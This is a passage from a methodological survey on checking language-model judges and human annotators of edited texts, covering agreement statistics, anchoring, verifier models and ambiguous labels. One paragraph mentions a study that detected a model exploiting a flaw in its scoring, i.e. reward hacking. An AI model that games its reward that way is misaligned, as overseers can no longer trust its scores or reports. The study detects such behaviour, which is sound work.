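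The screening model checked whether the facts were unchanged, the edit was of the requested kind, neither sentence referred to its source, and the two were similar in style. Another rule limited how much the length could change. Together these checks removed 24.2% of the edits. Human readers then decided whether the remaining edits made a claim go beyond its evidence.

Three annotators each labelled all 478 sentence pairs, of which 288 contained an edit meant to strengthen the claim and 190 an edit meant to be harmless. The researchers mixed the two groups and randomised the order of the sentences in each pair. The annotators didn't know which sentence was the original, what kind of edit they were looking at, or what any model had answered. They could say that one sentence claimed too much, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell. They also had to quote the words responsible, which lets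 others inspect the reasons for a disagreement.

The three annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairwise comparisons, with a kappa of 0.776, and all gave different answers on only two items. Chen and colleagues had planned to use two annotators and consult a third only about disagreements. Having the third annotator label every item made it possible to distinguish an annotator with a consistently different interpretation from a careless one.

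Before collecting any labels, the researchers decided to exclude any kind of edit for which annotators agreed on fewer than 75% of comparisons, even if it might have helped their results. They used raw agreement because kappa is misleading when nearly every correct answer is the same. For changes of tone, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.324. Almost every answer was that neither sentence claimed too much, so annotators would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance.

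Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, because annotators who always answered "neither" would have agreed perfectly on the harmless edits. These annotators did not do this, since the majority recognised the intended change in 246 of the 288 pairs in the other group of edits.

The seven judges changed their verdicts on 31.9% of the confirmed edits and 5.5% of the harmless ones. If the human check had not removed the 42 unconfirmed edits, and those edits were in fact harmless, the measured sensitivity would have been about 0.854 × 0.319 + 0.146 × 0.055 = 28%, almost four points too low.

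### Faults that only the readers found

The annotators confirmed 26 of the 45 edits (57.8%) that restated a single observation as a general rule, for example by changing "output rose" to "output rises". They agreed with one another as often on these edits as on the others, but they often agreed that the edit had not strengthened the claim. Reporting only how often they agreed would have hidden this failure.

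Some edits were supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but the generator added phrases such as "as is often observed", which look like filler but make a new claim about how often something happens. In the first batch, the majority said that 67.4% of 46 padded sentences had changed the strength of the claim. Chen and colleagues rewrote the generator's instructions three times without success. They then had a program reject edits containing any phrase from a fixed list, and the share fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

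However, agreement on these edits fell from 0.601 to 0.572. One annotator now thought that adding a description of something already named, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changed the claim in 32 of the 46 pairs. The other two thought so for only about three. The codebook had no rule for this case, so a better generator couldn't have solved the problem. Because agreement stayed below the required level, the researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit.

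The list of answers also lacked an option for "both sentences claim too much". Suppose a sentence already goes slightly beyond its evidence and the edit takes it further. An annotator would probably choose the edited sentence, and the edit would count as a change of label. But a judge that labeled both versions as overclaims would be right both times, and the researchers would record a missed change. They meant to start from well-supported sentences, which should make this uncommon. Asking the annotators to label each sentence separately would have identified such cases.

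### Checks in current practice

Many human checks are much smaller. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, had one language model sort another's wrong answers by cause: incoherent text, a failure to retrieve information, or something else. One of the researchers then labelled 50 answers blind and chose the same cause as the sorting model for 39 of them (κ = 0.633). A check by one person can't show how often two people would agree.

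The study also gives a more favourable figure for the two main causes, 37 matches out of 40. This figure excludes every answer that either the researcher or the model had put under "something else", which removes eight of the 11 disagreements. Such a comparison shows how well the two main causes can be told apart, but it does not test answers that fit neither.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used language models to detect when another model exploited a flaw in its scoring and whether its instructions or reasoning mentioned this. Two annotators each supplied 120 labels under the same rules as the models. The models matched the annotators on 88% of labels (κ = 0.76), while the annotators matched each other on 93% (κ = 0.85). The 93% helps in interpreting the 88% because it shows roughly how much agreement the rules allow. But the 120 labels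 cover two questions in three experimental settings, so the evidence for any one question or setting rests on far fewer labels.

UNMASK is Ravuru and Srivastava's method of finding cues and editing them out. They asked one graduate-level reviewer to check 100 edits that were meant to preserve the label. The label survived in 45 of 50 inference pairs and 49 of 50 online comments. The other five inference pairs were borderline cases, such as a change from "never" to "rarely", which the researchers counted as failures in order to be strict.

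| Check | Readers | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | one of the researchers | 39 of 50 verdicts match the model's | 65–87% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | one reviewer | 94 of 100 edits keep their label | 88–97% |
| Biddulph and Carroll | two annotators, 120 labels each | 88% of labels match the models' | 81–93% |
| Chen and colleagues | three annotators | 246 of 288 edits change the claim as intended | 81–89% |

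The intervals are Wilson intervals, with *n* = 120 for Biddulph and Carroll. They account only for sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if every reader had misunderstood the question.

Whether a 94% success rate is good enough depends on the size of the effect under study, and UNMASK's threshold is a fall of only three percentage points. Suppose one edit in ten accidentally turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a classifier that follows meaning lowers its probability of "contradiction" from 0.9 to 0.1 for those edits. The average fall over all the edits would be eight points, about the same as the 7.9 points that BERT lost when the editor removed negation words.

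Faulty edits probably don't explain the whole result, because the doubtful cases were mild. RoBERTa judged the same edits, and its probabilities hardly moved on three of the contradiction patterns, which would be odd if many of those edits had changed the label. But the audit covered only five edits per pattern. Even if all five are sound, the confidence interval for the share of sound edits in that pattern extends down to 57%.

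### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Approving or correcting a model's label is quicker than choosing one from scratch, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Suppose a model has accepted 100 edits, of which 20 actually failed, and a reviewer working independently would catch 18 of the failures. If the reviewer instead defers to the model on half the texts, they would catch only nine on average. The researchers would then report that 91 edits had worked, rather than the 82 an independent check would have found.

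Anchoring also raises agreement with the model. In Patel and colleagues' study, the researcher who checked the causes of wrong answers did not see the model's verdicts and agreed with 78% of them. Someone who saw the verdicts, automatically accepted half and judged the rest independently would agree with about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 89%. Reviewers who always accepted the model's verdicts would agree perfectly with it and with each other.

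The same paper includes a check in which a bilingual annotator did see the model's answers. A language model had matched pieces of Chinese text to the English words they translated, and the annotator marked each match as right or wrong. The annotator also checked the pieces the model had left unmatched, which is the only way to find matches it missed. The annotator marked only 67% of the proposed matches as right, so they were willing to overrule the model. But without a second annotator who worked from the texts alone, we can't tell how many of the model's mistakes the first one missed.

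An audit of accepted edits can anchor reviewers in a subtler way. If they know that every edit passed a model's check, they also know that the model answered "label kept" each time. Mixing in rejected edits removes that clue and also shows how many good edits the model wrongly rejected.

Researchers can measure anchoring by showing a model's labels to randomly chosen readers and deliberately making some of those labels wrong. If readers choose the wrong label for 8% of the mislabeled texts without seeing the suggestion and 30% when they see it, the suggestion raised the error rate by 22 percentage points. Correct labels show anchoring less clearly, because a reader who follows the model and one who reads the text will give the same answer.

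### Models as verifiers

Human checks are expensive, so researchers often use language models to judge which edits worked. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested two such verifiers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, against human labels from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had edited the reviews to change the reviewer's opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, and five other workers labelled the sentiment about each aspect before and after the edit.

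For 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b matched the majority of workers on whether the sentiment about an aspect had changed, about as often as a single worker matched the majority of the other four (90% to 91%). Qwen3-32B matched the majority less often (77% to 84%), mainly because it reported changes the workers hadn't seen.

Klein accepted an edit only if both models approved it. The sample contained 529 pairs and deliberately included all 89 edits that had failed according to the workers. These are the approximate counts, reconstructed from the published percentages:

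| | Both models accept | At least one rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit worked** | 220 | 220 | 440 |
| **Edit failed** | 14 | 75 | 89 |
| **Total** | 234 | 295 | 529 |

The two verifier models rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted had worked. But they also rejected half of the successful edits. Some of those rejections were reasonable, since the models also checked for awkward language and other changes of meaning, which the workers' labels don't cover.

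The 94% depends on how many edits were good to begin with. If a share *v* of all edits worked, and the verifiers accept 50% of the good ones and 16% of the failures, the share of accepted edits that worked is

0.5*v* / [0.5*v* + 0.16(1 − *v*)]

The result is 94% with *v* = 0.83, as in this sample, but 76% with *v* = 0.5. A verifier that works well on edits by careful crowd workers may therefore accept many failed edits when a language model has merely inserted keywords, even if its error rates stay the same.

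Rejecting good edits can also distort the results, because the verifiers probably don't reject them at random. Suppose half of the good edits are obvious changes that the verifiers accept, and half are subtle ones that they reject. If a judge detects 90% of the obvious changes and 50% of the subtle ones, its true sensitivity is 70%, but a test that uses only the accepted edits will give 90%. Klein compared results with and without the filter. The filter changed the size of the measured effects on CEBaB, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

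Klein also planted known errors in edits that both models had already approved. The table shows the percentage of these edits that still passed. It covers product reviews in which the original edit had added or removed a negation, with 50 edits per row.

| Planted error | gpt-oss-120b accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| None (same edit judged again) | 98 | 86 |
| Opinion reversed | 14 | 6 |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 68 | 16 |
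| Text garbled | 32 | 10 |
| Minor fact changed | 88 | 70 |

The verifiers caught most reversals, but gpt-oss-120b alone missed two-thirds of the changes in strength. Language-model judges had similar trouble detecting removed hedges in scientific claims. The last row isn't a failure, because the rules allowed minor changes of fact. Requiring two models to approve helped a great deal, but it also rejected 14% of the edits that the verifiers had accepted before.

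Two approvals don't guarantee a good edit. Klein had two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read samples of the approved edits, and they rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong. The newer models agreed on only 73% of all the edits they read, so their ratings can't establish which edits are good either. Klein therefore doesn't count these ratings as human validation.

### A check that a small team could run

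The design below tests whether judges that sort news follow meaning or keywords. It needs 2,400 readings, fewer than the 2,700 that the study by Wang and colleagues appears to need.

1. **Write the question first.** Ask "What is this item mainly about?" and do not mention models, edits or explanations. Offer the four topics, "two topics fit equally well" and "no topic fits". Give a rule for common mixtures, such as a story about a football club's debts. Let the readers practise on 20 texts, discuss them, and then discard those labels.
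2. **Make three edits of each original.** Take 200 news items and have one model write a paraphrase, an intended flip and a cue insertion for each, with the paraphrase and the insertion about equal in size. Add 100 of the originals unedited, for a total of 700 texts. Use judges from a different model family.
3. **Run a pilot.** Have people label 20 edits of each kind before producing the rest. If they think that many paraphrases have changed the topic, repair the generator or the codebook and start again with new texts.
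4. **Keep the readers blind.** Give each text to three people, which makes 2,100 readings, or 60 texts for each of 35 readers. Show one text at a time, without the original, the target label or any model's answer. No reader should see two versions of the same item.
5. **Fix the rules in advance.** Accept a label if at least two of the three readers choose it. Report texts without a majority as a separate group, and don't let the researchers settle them. Exclude any kind of edit on which raw agreement is below 0.75, and say so.
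6. **Measure anchoring.** Give the 100 unedited items to 15 further readers, 20 each, so that three people see every item. Attach a label that supposedly comes from a model and is wrong half the time. Compare their errors with those of the readers who saw no suggestion.
7. **Calculate the scores from the confirmed labels.** Use the intended flips that the readers confirmed for *R*, and the paraphrases and cue insertions that kept their label for *S*, with a separate figure for each. If readers confirm 150 of the 200 flips, the success rate of the generator is 75%, with an interval of 69% to 80%. For any result that combines several edits of the same item, resample whole items when calculating the interval.
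8. **Publish every vote.** Include the instructions, the order of the texts and each reader's individual answers, so that others can recount the ties.

This design treats the readers' majority label as correct, so it can test models but not the readers. Testing whether readers follow keywords would require a separate panel to set the correct labels first, using the codebook and with no time limit.

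## Ambiguous texts, errors and legitimate disagreement

When two of three readers label a text "sports", scoring against the majority label counts the third reader as wrong. That reader may have made a mistake, but the text may also support two labels, or the codebook may be unclear about which one applies.

### Three reasons for a disagreement

An error is a label that the text and the codebook rule out. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence arguing that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are not evidence that deterrence fails. GPT-4 overlooked the "not" and labelled the sentence an argument against the death penalty, a label that no reading of the sentence supports.

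A text is ambiguous when it supports more than one label under a clear rule. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Readers will choose entailment if they assume that a parachute brings people down safely, or neutral if they think the person may just be enjoying the flight. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for this pair, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral.

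A coding rule is ambiguous when readers understand a text the same way but the rule doesn't tell them which label to give it. In one of the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, coders had to decide whether parliamentary speeches used emotive rhetoric. In one speech, a minister thanks a colleague "who has run such an effective campaign". The sentence is clear, but coders may differ over whether a routine courtesy counts as emotive. The three coders agreed on this task no more often than they would have by chance.

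It can be hard to tell an error from an unclear rule. Pietroń and colleagues classify GPT-4's answer on one sentence, which gives the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants, as an error. Annotators had labelled the sentence an argument against nuclear energy, but GPT-4 answered "no argument" because it only states a fact. Whether a bare fact counts as an argument depends on the codebook, so this may not be an error.

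A single gold label, meaning the one label that researchers treat as correct, hides these differences. If a judge's answer doesn't match it, the judge may be wrong, the gold label may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. Looking up the original votes helps less than one might expect, as two SNLI pairs from Nie and colleagues show:

| Hypothesis | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|
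| The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman is listening to music. (The premise says only that she is wearing headphones.) | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |

Both pairs have the gold label "entailment", each by a three-to-two vote. A judge that answers "neutral" to both will lose two points, although its first answer is as good as the gold label and its second is almost certainly better.

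### One hundred labels per text

Nie and colleagues collected their labels for ChaosNLI, a data set in which the correct answer is a distribution over labels. It covers 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, and 1,532 items from a third inference task. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs whose majority label had received only three of the five original votes.

The researchers wanted to study disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the labels. Instead they tested workers on clear pairs, for which more than 95% of earlier readers had chosen the same label. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI task failed an entry test of five such pairs. One in ten of the later items was also a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. The remaining workers' accuracy levelled off at about 92%.

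That figure gives a rough idea of how many votes are mistakes. If careful workers still miss about 8% of clear pairs, the seven votes for entailment in the headphones example could all be mistakes, but the 50 votes in the parachute example are too many to explain that way.

With 100 labels per pair, the majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI pairs and 32% of the selected MNLI pairs. The original votes on those pairs were unusually close, so the changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

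Nie and colleagues then tested nine models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy was about 0.9 on items where people agreed most and about 0.5 where they agreed least. The researchers also measured how far each model's probabilities were from the distribution of human labels. For a human distribution *p*, a model's distribution *q* and their average *m*, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

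*D*(*p*, *q*) = √[ ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) ]

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Compared with the 100 readers | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Best of the nine models | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| A second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On the MNLI pairs, no model matched the first group's label distribution better than giving every label the same probability. The second group of people came far closer, so the distributions are stable enough to serve as a target. Majority labels are less stable, since the two groups' majorities differed on 6% of the SNLI pairs and 14% of the MNLI pairs, even with 100 votes per group.

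### Whether newer models reproduce human distributions

Newer models come closer to human label distributions in some ways, but they still tend to put most of their probability on one label. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and recorded the probability each model gave each label before and after it wrote out its reasoning. On SNLI pairs, reasoning raised average accuracy from 66% to 77% and brought the models' distributions about 10% closer to the human ones. On MNLI pairs, accuracy hardly changed, and the distributions moved about 8% closer.

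The researchers then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the choice of model explained most of the variation in how far the models' label probabilities were from the readers' labels, 83% on MNLI and 68% on SNLI. The reasoning therefore largely determines which label gets the highest probability, while the probabilities of the other labels depend more on the model.

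Other recent work also finds only partial success. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that LLMs capture emotion labels but not the uncertainty around them. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), earlier studies found that model labels reproduce some patterns of human disagreement, though results differ between models. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps.

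*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the recommendations of 25 models with people's preferences in described situations, and found the largest gaps where people disagreed most. This common result is less informative than it looks, because any model that gives the same answer each time it is asked about a situation will produce this pattern if it usually picks the majority's choice. Such a model will be 50 percentage points away from people where they split evenly but only five points away where it sides with a 95% majority, although it is no better at representing disagreement in the second case.

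### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues asked whether models and people disagree about the same texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and turned each study's task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. Three human coders and 13 models answered the questions using only the codebook. The coders worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases.

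To compare the two groups, the researchers set aside one coder at a time. A text counted as clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they disagreed. The researchers then checked how often the models matched the coder set aside, and averaged the results over all three coders.

They also measured disagreement among the models. If a share *p* of the models answers "yes", the measure is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. Agreement between coders is given as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The table divides the studies by whether the coders' alpha was above or below 0.4.

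| | Seven more reliable studies | Seven less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Coders with one another (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with coders (alpha), without Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models match the third coder, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models match the third coder, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

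Models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, except for Mistral 7B, the oldest model. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the coders.

The models' agreement with the coder set aside drops from 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. With only two labels, when the other two coders disagree, the coder set aside must side with one of them and form a two-to-one majority. The 0.66 therefore means that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of ambiguous texts, compared with half for a coin toss. The clear texts include some on which the coder set aside was the lone dissenter. Without those, the models would match the coders on roughly 93% of clear texts in the more reliable studies, so the true contrast is a little larger than the published one.

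The researchers also gave seven open models 64 versions of each prompt, and six of the models changed their labels significantly more often on the texts that had divided the coders.

Crowd workers labelled 20 texts from each study, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers disagreed with one another more on texts where the models or the coders also disagreed. The workers agreed with the coders less than the models did, by an average of 0.13 in alpha.

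Even experts disagreed. Five political scientists labelled 20 texts each from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed.

A clearer codebook helped in the one task where the researchers tried it, which used advisers' statements from Cold War crises. After they added definitions, exclusions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models' agreement with the coders reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The coders had written the new rules and already seen the texts, which may have helped them but can't explain the models' improvement. Crowd workers also disagreed less with one another under the new rules, although their agreement with the coders didn't rise significantly. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer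 instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and recent models are "observationally equivalent" when coding texts, and argue that researchers shouldn't presume the human label is right when a person and a model disagree.

The evidence supports that advice, with some limits. The three coders also wrote the paper and had no training in the individual tasks. In the three studies that allowed the comparison, they disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another. GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks and was also one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited models. Three additional studies with outside codebooks gave broadly similar results, so this is less likely to explain the findings.

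All 14 main tasks were also binary, so each text with a correct label had only one wrong label. These tasks can't show whether a person and a model who both misread a text misread it in different ways. Two of the three additional studies had more labels, but the researchers analysed agreement in those studies, not the types of mistakes.

### Dividing a model's errors between the task and the model

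Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Their method has three steps:

1. One set of annotators establishes the gold labels.
2. Two new annotators label a sample of the same items with the instructions that the model receives.
3. The researchers compare the new annotators' error rate with the model's.

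They tested the method on four education tasks with ordered labels, such as rating a sentence's grammar on a four-point scale. They treat a label one step from the gold label as a boundary error and a label two or more steps away as a conceptual error. For each type, if people have an error rate *H* and the model has an error rate *M*, the part they attribute to the task is

*T* = *M* × *H* / (*H* + *M*)

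and the rest, *M* − *T*, belongs to the model.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. The error attributed to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the two models, so almost all of the improvement came from a drop in the error attributed to the model. Better prompts gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues take these results as support for their method and as a sign that better models can't remove errors caused by ambiguity.

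But the formula produces much of this stability by itself. Suppose people get 10% of items wrong, and a better model gets 30% wrong instead of 40%. *T* falls only from 8% to 7.5%, while the model's part falls from 32% to 22.5%. The formula uses only the total error rates, so it would give the same result even if every error the better model avoided had been on an ambiguous text.

For the same reason, it can't show whether people and models missed the same items. If both miss 20%, the formula assigns half of the model's errors to the task, whether the two sets of missed items are identical or don't overlap. The task may well explain every error if the sets are identical, but there is little reason to blame it for any if they don't overlap. The second pair of annotators is still a good idea, but comparing their labels with the model's item by item would be more useful. That would also require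 more than the 20 items per task used for the main results.

### When the annotators were wrong

In a set of 200 sentences about the minimum wage, Pietroń and colleagues rechecked all 46 on which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the published label.

| On rechecking | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, annotators wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Annotators right, model wrong | 17 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
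| **Disagreements** | 31 | 35 |

42% of GPT-4o's supposed errors and 29% of o3-mini's were annotator mistakes. GPT-4o often did better by answering "no argument" when it was unclear which side a sentence supported without the surrounding discussion.

Crediting the models for these cases would raise their accuracy from 84.5% to 91% for GPT-4o and from 82.5% to 87.5% for o3-mini. The researchers point out that this would be premature because they didn't recheck sentences on which the model and the annotators agreed. Some of those shared labels may be wrong. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers also don't report whether the people who rechecked the sentences knew which label came from the model, so anchoring is possible.

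### Difficulty with the same texts and different mistakes

These studies don't necessarily contradict the suggestion by Wang and colleagues that inserted keywords mislead people more than models, because the two kinds of study use different material. Parliamentary speeches and campaign messages rarely contain words planted to suggest the wrong label, like those in the altered baseball report. People and models could find the same natural texts difficult and still react differently to planted words.

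Similar accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 texts with two possible labels, and both are right 80% of the time. Their agreement depends on where their errors fall:

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same text | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% |
| Always on the same texts | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

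If two judges each choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second term covers the cases where both are wrong, since they must then choose the same wrong label. With four topics, two judges could both mislabel a sports item and still disagree, if one calls it business and the other calls it world news.

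Some overlap will occur even if the two judges work in completely different ways. Suppose half the texts are easy, so both judges always get them right, and half are hard, so each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each judge is right 80% of the time overall, and they agree on 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 76% of texts. If their errors were independent across all texts, they would agree on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The eight-point difference arises only because both judges find the same texts hard.

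Image recognition researchers measure this overlap with a version of kappa called error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) explains. Error consistency compares how often two judges are both right or both wrong with how often they would be if their errors were independent. In the examples above, it is 0 for independent errors, 1 for errors on the same texts and 0.25 for the mixture of easy and hard texts.

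People differ from one another, so a value below 1 doesn't prove that people and models differ. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of image recognition, pairs of people averaged 0.489. The human–human values are therefore the right baseline for the human–model ones.

GPT-4o and o3-mini both disagreed with the annotators on 20 of the 200 minimum-wage sentences. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about five of these disagreements. Their error consistency was about 0.53. Wrong gold labels probably explain part of this overlap, because two careful judges will both appear wrong when the gold label is wrong.

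There is also evidence that people and models fail on different items. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Overall accuracy was similar, but agreement (kappa) between people and each agent was only 0.06 to 0.24, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 between models of similar ability. Most failures specific to people were comprehension errors, while those specific to models were split equally between comprehension and retrieval. Finding a passage in a large collection is very different from labelling a short text, so the result may not carry over to news items or film reviews.

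To find out whether people and models err differently on edited texts, researchers would need each reader's and model's labels for the same texts, plus correct labels from a separate panel. The clearest evidence would be texts that nearly all readers get right and nearly all models get wrong, or the reverse. For example, 18 of 20 readers might call an edited item sports while 12 of 13 models call it business. The same split should appear when new readers and new models label those texts. Each judge should also label some texts twice, because careless or random answers will make any two judges look different.

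Disagreement among models can help researchers find difficult texts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had also labelled, and accuracy fell as disagreement among the models rose. But this method will miss any text on which the models all make the same mistake. If "stock market" leads every model to label a baseball report as business, their agreement will make the text look easy. Researchers looking for cue errors should therefore also have people read some texts on which the models agree.

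### Scoring a judge when several labels are defensible

Most studies ask readers for exactly one label, which can make the gold label depend on how they break ties in their own minds. The half-edited film review, "The acting is superb, and I could not wait for it to end", is an example. Suppose 40 of 100 readers think that only "negative" is reasonable, and the other 60 think that either label is. If those 60 have to choose one label, the result depends on which way they lean:

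| How the 60 choose | Positive votes | Negative votes | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose negative | 0 | 100 | negative |
| Half choose each | 30 | 70 | negative |
| All choose positive | 60 | 40 | positive |

The readers hold the same views about the text in every row. A judge that answers "negative" is right in two rows and wrong in the third.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this effect with the formula

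*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

Here θ gives the shares of readers who, after careful reading, would accept only "positive", only "negative" or both. *E* describes lapses of attention, *F* describes how readers choose when they accept both labels, and *O* is the distribution of labels that researchers see. Researchers want to know θ, but they can't recover it from *O* without information about *E* and *F*, which single labels don't provide.

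Their solution is to ask readers to mark every label they consider reasonable. In the example, all 100 readers would mark "negative" and 60 would also mark "positive", whichever label they would have chosen if forced to pick one. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own approach.

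With such data, researchers can count a judge's single label as correct when at least a fixed share of readers, such as half, accepts it. Under that rule, either answer to the half-edit is correct. They should report results on clear texts separately, because a judge can easily score well on texts where almost any answer is acceptable. If the judge gives probabilities, they can compare these with the distribution of readers' labels and use a second group of readers as a benchmark, as Nie and colleagues did.

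A judge may also need an option for cases it can't decide. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and annotators could choose "unknown" instead of one of two opposing answers. For most models, the most common disagreement was the model choosing "unknown" while the annotator picked a side. Treating this as equivalent to choosing the opposite side would make the models look worse than they were.

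When researchers need a single total, they can report a range. Nakamura and colleagues count every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". For edited texts, if readers find that 60 of 100 edits clearly changed the label, 15 clearly didn't and 25 are ambiguous, the same method puts the generator's success rate between 60% and 85%. Narrowing the range would require a clearer codebook or better edits, because more votes on the same texts wouldn't make them less ambiguous.

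Asking readers for every label they consider reasonable also gives a better test of whether an edit has flipped the label. If it has, few readers should still accept the old one. The half-edit fails this test because all 100 readers still accept "negative", even if 60 would choose "positive" when they had to give one answer.
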